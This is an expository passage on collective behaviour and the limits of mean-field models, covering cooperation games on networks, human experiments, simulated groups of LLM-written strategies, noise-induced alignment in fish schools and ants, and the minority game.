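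In the snowdrift game, the share of cooperators is often lower on a grid than the mean-field equation predicts, and cooperation can even disappear. Science News' *Generous Players* describes how cooperators in this game form thin tendrils that leave them exposed to defectors. Compact clusters do not grow well because a player surrounded by cooperators does better by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo explains, cooperators in a cluster gain enough from one another to outweigh their losses to defectors along the boundary. Local interaction makes the mean-field prediction wrong in opposite directions in the two games, so knowing that a population is structured does not tell us whether the equation overestimates or underestimates cooperation.

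### Experiments with people

All these results assume a rule for how agents revise their choices. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues, 2012) replaced the usual imitation rule with behaviour measured in an earlier experiment on a grid. In that experiment, some people mostly defected and a few mostly cooperated, regardless of their neighbours. Others were "moody conditional cooperators", whose choice depended on their neighbours' last choices and their own. If a share c of the neighbours had just cooperated, a moody player cooperated with probability 0.38 + 0.62c after cooperating, and 0.15 − 0.10c after defecting. With half the neighbours cooperating, those probabilities are 69% and 10%.

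Nobody in this model looks at what the neighbours earn, and a cluster's high earnings therefore attract no imitators. In simulations of 10,000 players, the final level of cooperation was the same on a grid, on a random network, on a network with a few highly connected players, and in a well-mixed population. A mean-field equation predicts it accurately. If P is the chance that a moody player cooperates and c is now the share of the whole population cooperating, the population settles where

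P = (0.38 + 0.62c)P + (0.15 − 0.10c)(1 − P)

and c is the average over all three types. If 59% of people mostly defect (cooperating 20% of the time), 5% mostly cooperate (80% of the time) and the rest are moody, solving this gives about 24% cooperation. The equation probably works because the responses are straight lines. Averaging a straight-line response over many different neighbourhoods gives the same result as applying it to the average neighbourhood, except for any tendency of cooperative players to sit together.

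The network still affected how much individual players earned, because some had more cooperative neighbours than others. An accurate description of the level of cooperation can omit these differences in earnings.

The group then tested the prediction on 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012, *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*). They placed 625 students on a 25-by-25 grid, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an irregular network, where each had between two and sixteen. In each round, every student chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing from that encounter. Students could see what each neighbour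 had done and earned in the previous round.

Cooperation followed nearly identical curves on both networks, beginning at around 60%, dropping quickly to about 40%, and then drifting down to about 30% over 51 rounds. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round, cooperation was low from the start, though the same students had just finished the first treatment and may have carried their habits over. The students' choices depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on their own previous choice, but not on the differences in earnings they could see.

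Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, did find that a fixed network helped people cooperate. They put people on a ring and let them pay 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students had two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, well above what the rule requires. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when the students kept their places, but declined when the experimenters shuffled them every round. The difference in the second half was only just statistically significant (P = 0.039).

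The second experiment was a better test of the rule because it varied both the ratio and the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online, in sessions of about 24, and tried ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. When the ratio was greater than the number of neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the 15 rounds. Otherwise it kept falling. Cooperation also fell in the shuffled groups, so a high ratio was not enough without a fixed network.

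Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had become more likely than defectors to have cooperating neighbours, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Pair approximation tracks this clustering. The clustering did not appear when the ratio was too low, even when the initial level of cooperation was similar.

Rand and colleagues suggest that most earlier experiments had failed to find a benefit because their payoffs did not satisfy the rule. One used a ratio of 3 with four neighbours, and another a ratio of 2 with an average of 3.25 neighbours. But this cannot explain the result from Aragón. Its payoffs are equivalent to a ratio of (10 + 7)/(10 − 7), or 5.67, which is above both the grid's four neighbours and the irregular network's average of 3.13, so by the rule cooperation should have succeeded on both.

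Rand and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two other reasons. The Spanish experiment ran each network only once, so it produced only two independent observations despite the large number of students. The teenagers may also have experimented more. The second reason seems stronger, because random switching breaks up clusters and raises the ratio required for cooperation. In the online experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 5.1% of the time when conditions were favourable. According to the theory, this much switching raises the required ratio for four neighbours from 4 to 4.99, not far below the 5.67 in Aragón. Somewhat more switching among the students could have prevented stable clusters.

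However, people don't switch at a fixed rate. When the ratio was too low, the online cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time, so some of the switching may be a reaction to poor prospects. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups revised their choices differently, but no experiment has compared them under the same payoffs, network and instructions. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' mean-field equation describes people who ignore their neighbours' earnings well, but not people who form stable clusters.

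### Language models in groups of 4 and 64

Players can also meet in small groups that are formed anew each time, so they have no fixed neighbours. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this case with strategies written by language models. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They asked for a "Collective" attitude in half the prompts, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and a "Selfish" one in the other half. Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. Having the model write each strategy once, instead of asking it what to do every round, made large groups practical to study.

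The games extend the prisoner's dilemma to more players and last 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players keep one unit or contribute it to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute also keep their unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource either moderately or intensively. If everyone harvests intensively in a single round, they destroy a full stock for good. Players see only how many others cooperated.

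Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users played at least four games in random groups, and each compared total earnings with one random peer. A user had a 50% chance of copying the peer's model and attitude if the two had earned the same, and at most a 73% chance if the peer had earned far more. A user who switched drew a new strategy from the set matching the new model and attitude. Occasional random changes kept every combination of model and attitude available. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total reward the game allows and 100% at the highest.

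| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare was much lower in large groups in all three games. Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why cooperation did better in small groups in the public goods and common pool games. The makeup of small random groups varies a lot by chance, and a few consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups do very well, other users copy their members, even though Selfish users earn more than Collective ones within mixed groups.

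Suppose that in a simplified public goods game, Collective users contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else has contributed, while Selfish users never contribute. A group of four Collective users keeps cooperating, and each earns 40 points over the 20 rounds. In any mixed group, cooperation stops after the first round, and each Selfish user finishes with one more point than each Collective user.

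Whether a user gains by being Collective rather than Selfish depends on its three partners, who are drawn at random. If any of them is Selfish, being Collective lowers the user's score by half a point, since the user gives up one unit and gets half of it back. If all three are Collective, being Collective earns 40 instead of 21.5. With a share p of Collective users in the population, the average advantage of being Collective is 19p³ − 0.5, which is positive once p is above about 30%. In groups of 64, all 63 partners must be Collective for the user to gain, and the average advantage becomes 19p⁶³ − 0.97, which is positive only if p is above about 95%.

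At p = ½, one in sixteen groups of four is entirely Collective, while a group of 64 almost never is. Nearly all large groups have a mix close to the population average, so users have almost no unusually cooperative groups to copy.

A mean-field equation that gave every group the average mix of users would miss this effect and show Selfish users ahead in groups of every size. An equation that averages over all the groups that could form by chance captures the effect without tracking individual users. The first equation fails because it averages the mix before working out what happens in each group, the same error as replacing Granovetter's hundred thresholds with one average person.

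Chance could also help in another way, because a user who plays only a few games may look successful after a lucky draw of partners. Willis and colleagues tested this by raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out more of the luck. The results barely changed. In groups of four, the Collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell from 56% to 54% in the common pool game. Lucky draws are therefore probably not the main cause. The advantage in the simplified game above remains however many games each user plays, so it does not depend on lucky draws.

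Group size also changes the incentives directly. A contributor in the public goods game gets back half a unit in a group of four but only one thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. In the simplified game, this difference matters less than the chance that everyone in the group uses Collective. If contributors in groups of four faced the larger loss, the required share of Collective users would rise from about 30% to 37%, still far below the 95% required in groups of 64. The real strategies are more forgiving than those in the simplified game, so the exact figures won't apply to them.

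The collective risk game did not reward the Collective attitude in the same way, which may be because Collective strategies often led more than half the group to contribute. Total reward is highest when exactly half contributes, and a defector in a group above that level keeps its unit without endangering the benefit. As in the snowdrift game, the best choice can be the opposite of what most others are doing, so an agent can do better by defecting when most others cooperate.

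Testing each strategy separately also predicted group behaviour poorly. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible histories of three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Yet when each model's strategies played among themselves, Gemini's groups sustained cooperation best as the share of Selfish strategies grew. This seems to be because Gemini's Selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round.

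Even the share of Collective users does not reliably predict welfare. When Willis and colleagues made users more likely to copy higher earners, that share fell from 56% to 12% in groups of four sharing a common pool, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. By then 87% of users had adopted Gemini's Selfish strategies, which conserve the resource well in groups of that size.

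## Fish schools that align less as they grow

Chance helped small groups of language models cooperate by giving some groups an unusually cooperative mix of members. An experiment with fish shows that chance can also organise a group whose membership stays the same.

For *Noise-Induced Schooling of Fish* (2019), Jhawar, Morris and colleagues filmed young cichlids (*Etroplus suratensis*) in a round tank 180 cm across. The fish were 1.5 to 3 cm long and the water was 10 cm deep, so they moved almost in two dimensions. The team recorded groups of 15, 30 and 60 fish, for about three and a half hours at each group size.

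The researchers measured alignment by treating each fish's heading as an arrow of length 1 and averaging the arrows. The average, m, points in the direction the school is moving. Its length |m| is 1 if all the fish swim the same way and close to 0 if their headings cancel out.

With 15 fish, the most common values of m were close to full alignment, in any direction, with only a small peak around zero. With 30, the distribution of m peaked both at full alignment and at zero. With 60, the most likely value of m was zero.

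The 60 fish were usually partly aligned, even though zero was the likeliest single value of m. There are many ways for m to be long, one for each direction, but only one way for it to be zero, so a school can spend little time near zero. The team's fitted equation gives a typical |m| of about 0.65 for 60 fish. If the fish chose their headings independently, it would be about 0.13.

### The fitted equation

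Jhawar and colleagues estimated the equation directly from the films. For each value of m, they measured how m changed next on average and how much those changes varied. The result was

dm/dt = −2αm + √([2β(1 − |m|²) + 4α]/N) · η(t)

where N is the number of fish, η(t) is random noise of equal strength in every direction, α is 0.05 and β is 2.0, with time in seconds.

The first term steadily pulls the school towards disorder, with the same strength for every group size. Without noise, m would shrink by about a tenth each second and halve in seven seconds.

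The second term is the noise. Its variance is the expression in square brackets divided by N, so it is four times as large for 15 fish as for 60. The variance also depends on how aligned the school is, because the bracket equals 4.2 when m is zero but only 0.2 when the fish are fully aligned. Noise therefore quickly moves a disordered school toward alignment but has little effect on an aligned school, which tends to stay aligned for a while.

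As N grows, the noise shrinks towards zero and only the pull remains, so the equation for an infinite school predicts that any alignment will die out. This mean-field approximation fails here even if every fish is equally likely to interact with every other. Its only faulty assumption is that the population is very large.

*Deriving mesoscopic models of collective behaviour for finite populations* (Jhawar, Morris and Guttal, 2018) works through a simpler model in detail that shows where the terms come from. Each fish swims either left or right. It reverses spontaneously at rate α and copies the direction of another randomly chosen fish at rate β. Here m is the share swimming right minus the share swimming left.

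Spontaneous reversals produce the pull, because more fish are swimming in the majority direction and so more of them turn away from it. Copying doesn't add to the pull, because its effects cancel exactly. If 70% of the fish swim right, a left-swimmer is more likely than a right-swimmer to copy a fish going the other way, but there are fewer left-swimmers. In the earlier equation for two options, copying one random agent means f(x) = x, so dx/dt = 0.

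Copying still changes m by chance, most often when the school is evenly split, because a fish is then most likely to copy one with a different heading. When all the fish have the same heading, copying changes nothing. This is why the noise contains the factor 1 − m². Filming a fish alone would reveal only its spontaneous turns, because it would have no other fish to copy.

### The critical group size

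The equation also gives the share of time that a school spends at each value of m in the long run. Write u for the bracket 2β(1 − m²) + 4α, and P(m) for the long-run probability density. In a steady state, the flow of probability caused by the pull must balance the flow caused by the noise:

−2αmP = ½ d(uP/N)/dm

Dividing by uP/2N gives

d ln(uP)/dm = −4αNm/u

The derivative of u is −4βm, so the right-hand side equals αN/β times the derivative of ln u. Therefore uP is proportional to u raised to the power αN/β, and

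P(m) ∝ [2β(1 − m²) + 4α]^(αN/β − 1)

Jhawar and colleagues give this formula for the two-direction model. It also holds for the fitted equation, with |m| in place of m, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

The bracket is largest at m = 0, so disorder is the most likely state when the exponent is positive, and full alignment is the most likely when it is negative. The exponent changes sign at N = β/α = 40, between the groups of 30 and 60. This threshold is derived here from the fitted equation, and Jhawar and colleagues did not measure it directly.

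| Number of fish | Exponent | Density at full alignment, relative to m = 0 | Typical \|m\| (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.625 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| 30 | −0.25 | 2.1 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The last column falls smoothly, so a school loses order gradually as it grows, even around 40 fish, where the most likely value of m changes.

The ratio β/α is the number of times a fish copies another for each time it turns spontaneously. When one fish turns away from an aligned school, it soon copies another and realigns, unless others copy it first. Below the threshold of 40 fish, it usually realigns before the next fish turns away. In a larger school, spontaneous turns happen too often for copying to correct them one at a time.

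The group size at which the most likely state changes, given as 40, is approximate and much less well established than the fall in alignment. When the team discarded every frame in which a fish was within 15 cm of the wall, β fell to 1.85, which gives a threshold of 37. When they fitted simulations of the copying rule to each group size separately, the ratio of copying to spontaneous turning was about 17 for 15 fish, 26 for 30 and 37 for 60. This ratio should be constant if the rule is exactly right. The formula also does not produce the small central peaks that appeared with 15 and 30 fish.

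The formula gives the long-run distribution without simulation, so this kind of order is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It still does not appear in the equation for an infinite school.

### Copying one fish or several

Jhawar and colleagues concluded that each fish mostly copies one other fish at a time. This was surprising because in the standard model of flocking, which Tamás Vicsek and colleagues introduced in 1995, each agent takes the average direction of all its neighbours, with some error.

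Group size can distinguish between these rules. Suppose fish in the two-direction model also meet in threes, and when two swim one way and one the other, the third fish joins the majority. If this happens at rate c, it adds (c/2)m(1 − m²) to the equation. Unlike copying one fish, this interaction tends to enlarge any majority. *Noise-induced Effects in Collective Dynamics and Inferring Local Interactions from Data* (Jhawar and Guttal, 2019) shows that an even split becomes unstable when c is more than four times the spontaneous turning rate α. An infinite school then settles at |m| = √(1 − 4α/c).

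If fish followed this three-way rule ten times as often as they turned spontaneously, |m| would stay at about 0.77 in a school of any size. Copying one fish at a time cannot do this, even if it happens forty times as often as spontaneous turning.

The team tested the alternatives by fitting simulations to the observed alignment. In one set, fish could copy in groups of up to five. In the best fits, they copied a single other fish at a rate of about 7 to 9 per second and used the larger interactions at a rate of 0.04 per second or less. In another set, each fish took the average heading of two or more others, and the fit was much worse. For 60 fish, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and observed distributions, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.05 with copying and 0.57 with averaging over two others.

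Experiments at only one group size could easily have missed the difference. In *Data-driven discovery of stochastic dynamical equations of collective motion*, Nabeel, Jadhav and colleagues (2023) simulated 30 agents moving in space that either copied one neighbour, averaged two, or averaged all those within a certain distance. With suitable rates, all three rules produced an average |m| of about 0.8. But the equations extracted from the simulations had a pull towards disorder under the first rule and a push away from it under the other two.

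The fish data do not rule out three-way interactions that are too weak to make disorder unstable, because a school with such interactions behaves much as it would with copying alone. The result also depends on the assumption that the fish have no memory. In opinion models, people who become more reluctant to change their view the longer they hold it can sustain order in large populations, even if they copy only one person at a time. Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2025) note in *Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* that such reluctance acts like a form of group copying. Like strong three-way interactions, strong reluctance would therefore not fit the fish data, but weak reluctance might.

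A bigger difficulty is that, in the fitted equation, any fish can copy any other regardless of distance. This is reasonable only for a compact school. Jhawar and colleagues also filmed groups of 120 and 240 fish, which were even less aligned. But in these groups, fish in one part of the tank sometimes swam in a different direction from the rest, so the team left them out of the main analysis.

*Three-body Interactions Drive the Transition to Polar Order* (Chatterjee and Goldenfeld, 2018) presents a flocking model in which copying one other agent likewise produces only short-lived local patches of alignment, whereas three-way interactions can align the whole flock. The patches appear only below a critical density equal to the copying rate divided by the rate of spontaneous turning. The same ratio sets the fish threshold, but there it limits the total number of fish rather than the number of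 agents at each location.

Nabeel and colleagues found that when agents interact only over short distances, the variance of the noise can fall more slowly than 1/N as group size N increases. In real schools of 15 to 60 fish, the variance followed 1/N well. They suggest that the fish may interact over a large enough distance to be nearly well mixed, or that models of this type may be too simple for real schools.

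Large schools can lose alignment for other reasons. In *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools of Fish*, Hang, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated fish that respond to what they see and to water flow. Schools of 100 and 1,000 stayed highly aligned, but larger ones kept splitting into subgroups that moved in different directions. In *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (2026), a model in which fish seek particular positions in the school gives |m| near 1 in most schools of 30 or fewer, while larger ones sometimes swarm with |m| around 0.1. A fall in alignment with group size is therefore weak evidence for noise-induced order. The stronger evidence from the cichlids is that the average change in m was towards disorder at every group size, even in groups that were usually aligned.

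### Noise that creates order and noise that blurs it

Noise usually blurs a pattern that would exist without it. If the cichlids had the same pull towards disorder but noise with a constant variance σ²/N, the long-run density of m would be proportional to exp(−2αNm²/σ²). Smaller schools would stray further from disorder, but disorder (m = 0) would remain the most likely state for every N.

The fish equation behaves differently because its noise weakens as alignment increases. Jhawar and Guttal call order "noise-induced" if it comes from noise in the group and is absent from the equation for an infinite group. The majority rule described earlier does not meet this definition, because its equation for an infinite group already leads from any uneven split to consensus.

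Ants may be another example of noise-induced order. When a colony has two identical food sources, most of the ants often gather at one and later switch to the other. *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies* (Biancalani, Dyson and McKane, 2013) explains this with the two-direction model, in which ants recruit one another and occasionally change source on their own. The equation for an infinite colony predicts an even split. When recruitment was a thousand times as frequent as spontaneous changes, simulated colonies of 500 ants spent most of their time almost entirely at one source, whereas colonies of 1,500 were usually split almost evenly.

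Real ants could still be following a rule that creates two stable states without noise. The critical colony size can be used to test this, because only noise-induced order should disappear above it. The recruitment rates are hard to measure, so Biancalani and colleagues showed how to estimate the critical size from how long colonies of different sizes take to switch on average. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) extends the model to food that slowly runs out. A colony that has just switched is then unlikely to switch again soon, but becomes more likely to leave the longer it stays.

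Physicists call the same process the noisy voter model, in which people copy one random acquaintance and sometimes change their minds spontaneously. Llabrés and colleagues explain that the model's change from order to disorder exists only in finite populations. When people respond to several others at once, the change can persist in an infinite population. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, similarly distinguishes consensus that arises from random fluctuations in finite populations from consensus that the average dynamics produce. Group size also matters when language models settle on a shared name, but this does not show that noise creates their agreement.

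Noise can also make a group's behaviour depend on its past. *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish* (Chan and Kanso, 2025) describes a simulation of 100 fish that avoid close neighbours, align with those at a medium distance and approach those further away. When the alignment distance rose past about 3.1 body lengths, the group changed from circling to swimming in parallel. When Chan and Kanso then reduced the distance, the fish often kept swimming in parallel well below 3.1.

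Chan and Kanso argue that only one pattern is stable on each side of the transition, and that this memory arises because the group can linger in the other until noise dislodges it. Researchers had often attributed this kind of memory to two patterns that are both stable under the same conditions. The memory was strongest at an intermediate level of noise and nearly vanished at a high level. A simple equation for |m| reproduced the main features, but Chan and Kanso chose its form to match the simulations instead of deriving it from the rules for individual fish. In that equation, parallel swimming exists as a state even without noise. Noise affects when the group switches patterns, whereas in the cichlid equation alignment lasts only because of noise.

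## The minority game and the role of differing strategies

The cichlids copied one another, and their alignment would vanish in an infinitely large school. Drivers choosing between two roads, by contrast, do better by avoiding the road most others take. Groups like this can organise themselves at any size, and in the minority game, the best-studied model of them, the outcome depends on lasting differences among the members.

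The minority game grew out of the El Farol bar problem, which Arthur (1994) posed in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. A hundred people decide independently each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If they all forecast attendance in the same way, their shared belief in the forecast makes it wrong, because all hundred go when it is 40 and nobody goes when it is 80. The same forecast might have served one person well if the others had used different methods. Arthur concluded that expectations "will be forced to differ."

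Arthur then simulated a hundred people and gave each a few random forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, but the rules in use kept changing. Arthur explained that if 70% of people kept expecting a crowd for a long time, only 30 would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, so more people would start going.

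An equation for the average person could also give an attendance of 60, since a crowded bar puts people off and an empty one attracts them. But it would not show how far attendance swings around 60 from week to week, and the size of those swings determines how many evenings are spoiled.

### The rules of the game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to two equal choices. In each round of their minority game, an odd number N of agents each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The agents know which side won each of the last m rounds, but not by how much.

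A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2^m possible records of the last m winning sides. With m = 3 there are eight records, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each agent draws a few strategies at random before the game, usually two, and keeps them throughout. After every round, each strategy that would have given the winning choice gets a virtual point, even if the agent did not use it. The agent plays its highest-scoring strategy and breaks ties at random.

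Take three agents with m = 1, so that they know only the last winner. The game starts with an invented record, B, and A then wins the first two rounds. The third round goes like this:

| Agent | Strategy in use (points) | Other strategy (points) | Choice | Points afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always A (2) | opposite of last winner (1) | A | 2 and 2 |
| 2 | same as last winner (1) | always B (0) | A | 1 and 1 |
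| 3 | opposite of last winner (1) | always B (0) | B | 2 and 1 |

Agent 3 is alone on side B and wins. The other two agents' unused strategies would have chosen B, so each gains a virtual point and now ties with the strategy its agent used.

Agent 1's unused strategy received a point for choosing B, but it would have lost if agent 1 had used it, because B would then have had two agents and A would have won. The scoring ignores an agent's own effect on the result, and this matters even in very large groups.

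### Crowds and coordination

Let D be the number of agents on side A minus the number on side B. The number of winners is (N − |D|)/2, so a large imbalance wastes places on the winning side. The usual measure of this waste is σ², the average of D². If everyone tosses a coin, σ² = N, so σ²/N is 1. (Some papers measure the variance of the attendance on one side instead, which is a quarter as large.)

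In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated games with 11 to 1,001 agents and two strategies each. They found that σ²/N depends almost entirely on α = 2^m/N, the number of possible records per agent. With 101 agents and short memories, the group did much worse than coin-tossers. It did best at m = 6, and with longer memories σ² slowly rose back to the coin-tossing level. Savit and colleagues put the minimum near α = 0.5, but it is at 0.3374 in the exact solution for an infinite population. Simulations locate the minimum only roughly, partly because one more round of memory doubles α (with 101 agents, from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6).

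Agents with short memories do badly because they move in crowds. The first time a particular record of recent winners comes up, the agents split roughly evenly, and one side, A, wins narrowly. Every strategy that chooses A after this record gains a point. The next time the record comes up, an agent chooses B only if both its strategies do, which has a one in four chance. About three-quarters of the agents therefore choose A and lose. The strategies that choose B now catch up, so the agents split evenly the third time and the cycle starts again.

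With 101 agents, a three-to-one split leaves about 25 winners out of a possible 50. The imbalance grows in proportion to N, so σ²/N gets worse as more agents join.

No agent can exploit these crowds with the available strategies. In a game with m = 4 and 101 agents, Savit and colleagues found that each side was equally likely to win after any record of the last four winners. A record of the last five winners helped predict the next one, but the agents' tables covered only four. When α is large, however, some agents win more than half the time, because there are too many possible records for the population to remove every pattern.

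### Why an average agent fails

Neither N copies of a typical agent nor a population of average agents can produce the minimum of σ²/N, where agents do much better than if they chose at random. The copies would have the same two strategies and scores, so they would all choose the same side, nobody would win, and σ²/N would equal N. Averaging the agents' random tables gives an agent that is equally likely to choose either side after any record. A population of these agents would choose independently at random, and σ²/N would be 1 for every value of α.

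Challet and Zhang came close to testing the first version. They repeatedly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best, which kept its parent's strategies but started with fresh scores. The population's performance improved when they sometimes changed one of the clone's strategies. When they copied the strategies exactly, the population filled up with clones of the best player and there was "tremendous waste".

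Studying agents one at a time does not help either. An agent playing against a fixed sequence of winning sides will come to favour whichever of its strategies fits that sequence better, but this does not show how many other agents will choose the same side.

### Frozen differences and the exact solution

In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina solved the game for very large populations using methods from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random but fixed strengths. The agents' strategies are also random and fixed, a property physicists call "quenched disorder".

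Their version gives each agent two strategies and awards points in proportion to the size of D, a scoring choice that makes little difference to the results. A strategy's score depends on its performance across all 2^m records, so an agent's preference between its strategies changes slowly. The quantity qᵢ is the share of rounds in which agent i uses its first strategy minus the share in which it uses its second. An agent with qᵢ = 1 or −1 always uses the same strategy and is called "frozen".

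Suppose that side A is usually overcrowded after a certain record. Strategies that choose B after that record gain points, agents shift towards them, and the overcrowding shrinks. Write D̄ for the average of D after a given record. The combined effect of these shifts is to reduce

H = the average of D̄² over all records.

H measures predictability. If it is zero, the record gives no clue about which side will win. In Schelling's city, selfish moves raised a quantity that was not total welfare, and here selfish learning lowers one that is not total waste. The two are related by

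σ² = H + ½ Σ(1 − qᵢ²)

where the sum is over all agents and represents the randomness of those who keep switching. The factor ½ appears because two random tables disagree about half the time, and switching between them matters only when they do. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, a review, notes that H is not an exact guide to the learning process, but it can still identify where the game settles.

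Challet and colleagues next calculated the lowest possible H, which depends on the strategies the agents happened to draw, and averaged it over all possible draws. They had to work out how the differing agents respond to one another before averaging, because averaging the strategies first would have cancelled the differences, just as averaging the thresholds first gave the wrong answer for Granovetter's crowds. They used the replica method, which involves taking n copies of a population, with the same draw of strategies in every copy, and then letting n shrink to zero. In a large population, nearly every draw gives the same H per agent, so the average also describes a single game.

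The solution predicts the whole distribution of qᵢ, including how many agents are frozen. Solving the equations for a few values of α gives:

| α | Frozen agents | H/N | Part due to switching | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.337 | 66% | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| very large | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the best point, waste is about a ninth of what coin-tossers produce. H also first reaches zero at this point, which a counting argument explains. For H to be zero, the two sides must balance on average after each of the 2^m records, giving 2^m conditions. Each agent who still switches contributes one adjustable number, its qᵢ, while frozen agents contribute none. The conditions can just be met when there are as many switching agents as records, so the switching share of the population equals α, which is about 34% at the transition.

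Below the transition there are more adjustable numbers than conditions. Many different states then make H zero, and the agents' initial preferences determine which one they reach. Above the transition there is only one resting state, which the agents reach whatever their initial preferences.

Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, find that with S strategies per agent the transition comes at about α = S/2 − 0.6626, which is 0.84 for three strategies and 1.34 for four. When the game is predictable, an agent can gain by considering more strategies. But if every agent does so, the transition moves to a higher α, which may leave the group on the worse side of it. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by pursuing their own interests.

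This is a mean-field theory in the broad sense, because it keeps a whole distribution of agents. An agent in the minority game has no neighbours and responds only to the overall result, which is the same for everyone. *The Minority Game*, another review, therefore calls the problem "manifestly mean-field". The theory succeeds where a description based on the average agent fails, because it lets agents with different tables respond differently to that shared result. Their strategies never change, so these differences last, whereas in other settings learning can make agents more alike. The equations locate the transition without simulation, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

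The solution misses the crowds below the transition. H is zero there, so the formula limits σ²/N to at most ½, yet simulated groups often do far worse than agents choosing at random. The formula assumes that agents switch independently of one another, but in a crowd they switch together. Marsili and colleagues found that their theory, which follows slow changes over many rounds, misses the rapid alternation between one appearance of a record and the next. The crowds disappear if agents only slightly favour the strategy with the higher score instead of always using it.

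### Real and invented histories

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna found that the game's past hardly matters, even though agents seem to learn from it. Cavagna replaced the record of recent winners with a random string of the same length, drawn afresh each round and shown to every agent. With 101 agents, σ² was the same as before for every memory length m, including the minimum at m = 6. Memory length therefore matters mainly because it sets the number of situations to which agents can respond differently.

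All the agents had to receive the same string. When Cavagna gave each agent its own invented history, the agents did no better than if they had chosen at random. Their tables can offset one another only if all the agents look up the same row. A shared signal can therefore coordinate a group even if it contains no information about what will happen.

Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, showed that this equivalence has limits. Above the transition, real histories give a noticeably lower σ² than random ones. The game is partly predictable there, so some histories come up more often. Agents face fewer situations in practice, which has the same effect as lowering α. Below the transition, Challet and Marsili found no difference, since each side is equally likely to win and all histories are equally common. But *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority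 game* later reported a difference when α is below about 0.2, and Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also found one below the transition. Random histories approximate the standard game well, but not exactly.

### Agents who allow for their own influence

In the three-agent round, agent 1 overrated its unused strategy because it ignored how its own choice would change the result. In a large population this error looks negligible, because one agent changes D by very little compared with its typical size of about √N.

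The error still matters because it always has the same sign. When an agent uses a strategy, its own choice adds one to the number on that side, which lowers the strategy's score. The rest of D sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it, so most of its effect cancels over many records, but the agent's own small effect does not. A strategy therefore looks worse once the agent starts using it, and the agent keeps switching to others that look better only because it isn't using them. Marsili and colleagues compare this to Murphy's law.

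Adding a bonus η to the score of the strategy in use corrects for agents' neglect of their own influence on the outcome. With η = 1, the bonus roughly offsets the error. Each agent then settles on a single strategy, and the group ends up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by being the only one to change strategy. With this correction, learning reduces σ² itself instead of H. At α = 1, for example, the theoretical lower limit on σ²/N in such an equilibrium is about 0.19, compared with 0.35 for agents who ignore their influence. Simulations came close to the 0.19 limit.

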